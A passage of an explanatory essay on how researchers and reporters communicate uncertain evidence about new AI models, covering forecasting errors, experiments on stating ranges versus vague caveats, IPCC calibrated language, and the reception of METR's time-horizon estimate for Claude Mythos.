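One surprise is weak evidence, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, but the institute found the same pattern on three other AI benchmarks. Averaged over all four, the superforecasters gave about a 10% probability to what happened and the experts gave about 25%. In an earlier contest that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021, forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but the best score was 50%.

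In these errors, as in the verdicts on GPT-5 and AISI's estimates, people expected AI to improve more slowly on tests than it did. AISI had to revise its estimates to show faster progress even though it had direct access to the models. Friedman made a different mistake, overestimating how fast the world would change. A good guess in April would have been that models would soon do better on AISI's tests than most people expected, and that attackers would take months to make much use of the models.

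The institute found no clear relationship between how accurate people had been on the short-term questions and how worried they were about AI destroying humanity, so a forecaster's record on benchmarks also doesn't show whether their view on extinction is right.

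## How can researchers speak about a new model while the evidence is incomplete?

A researcher who takes a reporter's call on launch day usually knows that the evidence is thin. Saying so may lower readers' trust in the researcher and lead the reporter to quote someone more confident instead. In large experiments, psychologists found that the loss of trust is small when the speaker gives a range of numbers, and bigger when the speaker only says that things are uncertain. There is less evidence on whether reporters drop careful speakers from their stories.

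### Ranges and vague words

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiments. Four were online, with 4,249 people, and a fifth ran on the live BBC News website with 1,531. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing one figure, such as the number of people then unemployed in Britain (1,484,000). One group saw only the figure. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows the average ratings, where 7 is the highest.

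| | Figure only | Figure and range | Figure and vague words |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain is the number? | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| How far do you trust the number? | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| How far do you trust the report's writers? | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain, as it should, and the small drop in trust could have been due to chance. The vague words lowered trust in the number by a full point.

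When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online experiments, they found that ranges reduced trust slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for vague words. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, there is about a 65% chance that a random person who read the vague words trusts the number less than a random person who read the bare figure. For the range, the chance is about 54%, where 50% would mean no difference.

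Two smaller findings are useful to anyone drafting a quote. Adding only "estimated" or "around" to a number had no effect, because readers did not notice that these words expressed doubt. Halving or doubling the width of the range also made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers who don't know the subject probably can't tell a wide range from a narrow one unless somebody explains it.

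Some readers of a real story on the BBC site on 15 October 2019 saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They thought the figure less certain than other readers did, but trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist just as much. The readers surveyed had agreed to take part and mostly trusted the statisticians already, so the result may not hold for hostile readers. But in the online experiment on immigration, a divisive subject in Britain, people who disliked immigration reacted to the stated uncertainty in the same way as everyone else, although they trusted the figures less.

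*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test early in the pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding the range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7, and expressing the uncertainty in vague words lowered it by 0.26. A second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, included a forecast of deaths for the coming week. Adding a range did not detectably lower trust in either the current figures or the forecast. This matters for AI because many claims about new models are forecasts.

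Admitting uncertainty did little harm to trust in these experiments, but Kerr and colleagues found no case in which it raised trust. Averages also hide disagreement among readers. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, earlier studies found that between 25% and 49% of people saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

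It is less clear how far these findings apply to AI, because the figures in the experiments came from official statisticians, whereas most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. Kerr and colleagues also separate direct uncertainty, which is about a number, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind it. On launch day the larger doubts tend to be indirect. For example, the company chose the tests, nobody outside has run the model, or the test networks had no defenders, as in the AI Security Institute's first evaluation of Mythos. A numerical range cannot express these doubts. A specific caveat such as "the networks had no defenders" should work better than "there is some uncertainty" because it tells readers what is missing, but the experiments did not test such caveats.

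### Words with fixed meanings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, defines the words it uses for uncertainty, a practice called calibrated language. In its reports, "virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90% and "likely" at least 66%. "About as likely as not" means 33% to 66%, while "unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. A separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, describes how much evidence there is and how consistent it is.

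Readers often miss the definitions of probability terms. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) reported that people in 24 countries read the terms in IPCC sentences as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so "very likely" sounded less probable than it was meant to and "very unlikely" sounded more probable. Printing the numbers beside the words brought readers closer to the official meaning. The IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales are also easy to confuse. Low confidence in a finding means that the evidence is poor, not that the finding is improbable.

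AI evaluators use similar words without a shared scale. In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for advanced projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. This is a good caveat because someone could supply each of those things. In September, METR (2026) wrote of Mythos 5.2 that it was "uncertain, but think it's unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research. Readers can't tell from those words how much more worried METR had become. A percentage beside each verdict would have shown this, but headline writers could then have quoted the number without its caveats, as happened with Hubinger's 10%.

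A launch-day commentator has an hour to settle on wording, not the years the IPCC has, but a laboratory or institute could still publish its scale for expressing uncertainty in advance and use it every time.

### What METR's "16 hours" measured

On 8 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, METR published its estimate of the model's time horizon. METR's chart of time horizons is among the most influential in AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a study by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that The New York Times has called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire".

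METR has 228 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to attempt each one, typically about four people per task, and takes an average of the successful times. (For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.) It then runs the AI model on every task several times and fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length)

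The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure. The number a reflects how capable the model is, and b reflects how quickly it gets worse as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, meaning it succeeds on half of tasks that long, and assume for illustration that each doubling of task length halves its odds of success. Its odds are then 1 to 1 on 16-hour tasks, 2 to 1 (67%) on 8-hour tasks, and 4 to 1 (80%) on 4-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is only 4 hours. A headline writer could describe the same model as a "16-hour" or a "4-hour" AI.

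The hours in a time horizon describe how hard a task is for a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A 50% horizon also does not mean an even chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

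METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The interval is wide because only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR called measurements in this range unstable and warned on its chart that anything above 16 hours is unreliable.

"At least 16 hours" is awkward because it sounds like a floor, but the interval starts at about half that length. The interval's width is also easy to underestimate. Going from 8.5 to 55 hours takes about 2.7 doublings, which is almost eleven months of progress if horizons double every four months, as they did on the fast recent trend.

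It even includes the score of the previous leader, Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours. That doesn't mean Mythos might be no better, because comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual estimates. One of the measure's main authors explained this in a list of its limitations that METR (2026) published in January, noting that models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. But he also said he had "no idea" whether the true value for an earlier model, Opus 4.5, was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes.

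### How people took it

The Decoder reported the interval and the five tasks, but posts on social media were less careful. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph, and someone joked that horizons would one day reach 580 times the age of the universe. METR had declined to give a precise number because its test had too few long tasks, and that refusal frightened some readers.

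Within days Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He objected that 50% success is a low bar when the main weakness of such systems is unreliability, and that the graph covers software tasks, not general intelligence. He also thought people were extending the curve without considering that growth could slow, and pointed out that a baby that doubles its weight in four months will not keep doubling it at that rate until college.

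Marcus's points about reliability and software are correct, and METR makes both on its own page. He also called the worry about a broken graph a red herring, since the test had plenty of room left at 80% or 95% success. That is only partly right. METR fits one curve with two adjustable numbers to all of a model's results, so its 80% figure isn't independent and relies to some extent on the same few long tasks. METR's author estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length.

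Later evidence on the trend is mixed. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities were still improving exponentially six months after Marcus's post. But models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR staff asked them to design new tests for AI and found none of the results useful.

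*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on real work inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. This supports Marcus's warning about extrapolation more than it discredits METR, because other people made the inflated projections.

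ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however he handled the human task times, but that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. Nguyen and Fithian found that, for AI models, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take them 30, so a tenfold jump in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's chart is good evidence that models have improved fast, but poor evidence of exactly how good any one model is, which is mostly what news stories about a release try to report.

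A public statement of the Mythos result could run like this:

"On a set of mostly programming tasks, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had about an even chance of finishing work that takes a skilled person two working days. The true length could plausibly be anywhere from one working day to seven, because the test had only five tasks that long. This measures how hard the work is, not how long the model can run unsupervised. It does not show that the model is reliable or equally good at other kinds of work."

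The range is in the first sentence because a reporter with little space will cut the second. It is in working days instead of hours because readers pay little attention to the width of a range they can't picture, and most people can picture the difference between a day of work and a week and a half of it.

### Preparing before the launch

Wording helps only if there is something to report. Researchers and institutions can get better evidence or better comments into the early stories in several ways, all of which have drawbacks.

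The Science Media Centre, a charity that opened in London in 2002, collects scientists' comments on breaking stories and sends them to journalists, often within hours. It asks the scientists to declare their interests and publishes the declarations with the quotes. A reporter with no contacts in a field gets several named experts instead of one company's press release. But the quality of fast comments is limited by what the experts have seen, which on launch day may be only the announcement. Critics have complained that ready-made quotes replace reporting, and that the centre takes some of its funding from companies. A newspaper can also print a quote without the declaration, which would leave out the most useful part in AI, where many of the people who understand the newest models work for a developer or sell a rival product. The evidence for the method comes mainly from the experience of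 journalists and press officers.

Giving independent testers early access, on condition that they publish nothing before the launch, addresses the problem more directly because the first stories could then include an outside result. The main difficulty is time, since a full time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. It tested Mythos Preview in March and published in May, after the alarm in April. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR did the work unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR disclosed all this at the top of the page, so readers can judge the arrangement, although disclosure does not make it independent.

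METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal information, but under tighter restrictions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list what was missing. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Newsroom America reduced this to a claim that AI might be doubling the pace of Anthropic's progress, which it said had set off fears of runaway self-improvement. The public had no way to check that figure.

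It takes researchers little effort to make predictions before the results come out. On 7 April, a month before METR published its estimate, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used the model's scores on other benchmarks to predict a time horizon of about 16 hours. METR's result was consistent with that prediction, but its interval was wide enough to include 10 hours and 50 hours too. Marcus also made a checkable prediction, that Mythos would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much online freelance work an AI system can do.

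METR's original paper of March 2025 projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, that takes about 3.4 more doublings, so even at the older, slower pace of six or seven months each, AI would get there in early 2028. Public predictions like this let anyone see which way a forecaster tends to err. But people predict what is easy to score, and a correct guess about a benchmark is little evidence of what will happen with jobs or cyberattacks. Commentators who never commit to a number also avoid having their mistakes recorded.

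Researchers can use dated updates to correct errors after publication. METR's page has a log of changes, which includes the warning about Mythos and a correction on 3 March. METR (2026) explained later that month that the mistake was in the fitting, and that fixing it lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Visitors to the page can easily find the log, but screenshots of the old chart still show the old estimates. METR also warns readers not to treat the log as a complete record, and for months the page had no figure for GPT-5.5, which had matched Mythos on hacking tests.

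### Does caution leave the field to the confident?

Declining the interview is the simplest response to thin evidence, and it protects the researcher's reputation and keeps one more guess out of the news. But the reporter still has to file a story, and may turn to someone who knows less and sounds more certain. Tetlock found that the most sought-after experts were also the most overconfident, which suggests that this happens, though he studied politics rather than AI.

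Researchers can still comment without claiming false certainty. For *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people predicted things such as sports results after hearing from an adviser. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but not of those who gave a probability or a range. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one who gave uncertain advice over the one who gave a flat prediction. A researcher can therefore say "I'd put it at 30%" confidently.

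Press officers similarly fear that careful press releases get no coverage. Rachel Adams and colleagues tested this in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019) by suggesting more careful wording for 312 health press releases. The releases that ended up with careful headlines and claims got about as much coverage as the others, and some of the careful wording carried over into the news stories. However, press offices often ignored the suggestions, which weakens the comparison. Journalists are also under less pressure when covering a diet study than a model launch that many outlets report almost at once.

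### What reporters can do

Most advice to journalists is professional judgement, and some of it fits the evidence better than the rest. In 2023 Paris Martineau, a technology reporter, told Columbia Journalism Review that newsrooms should add ground rules to their style guides, such as a ban on describing chatbots as if they were human. Such a ban may help accuracy, but Hou and colleagues later found that humanlike wording made little or no difference to what readers believed. The magazine also suggested that editors reconsider whose comments on AI count as news, which addresses the sourcing patterns that Vicsek and her colleagues found.

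Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic told Straight Arrow News that a healthy press should concentrate on what is possible now, not on hypothetical futures. Following that advice would have kept the wilder claims about Mythos out of the news in April. It would also have made it harder to report the warning that cheap models would soon give ordinary criminals better tools. By November, Britain's cyber agency was describing that as fact.

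A reporter can cover a forecast without endorsing it by printing what would show it to be wrong and by when, then checking whether that happened. This would supply the follow-up that Marisa Porto found missing, but it would take up a reporter's time months later.
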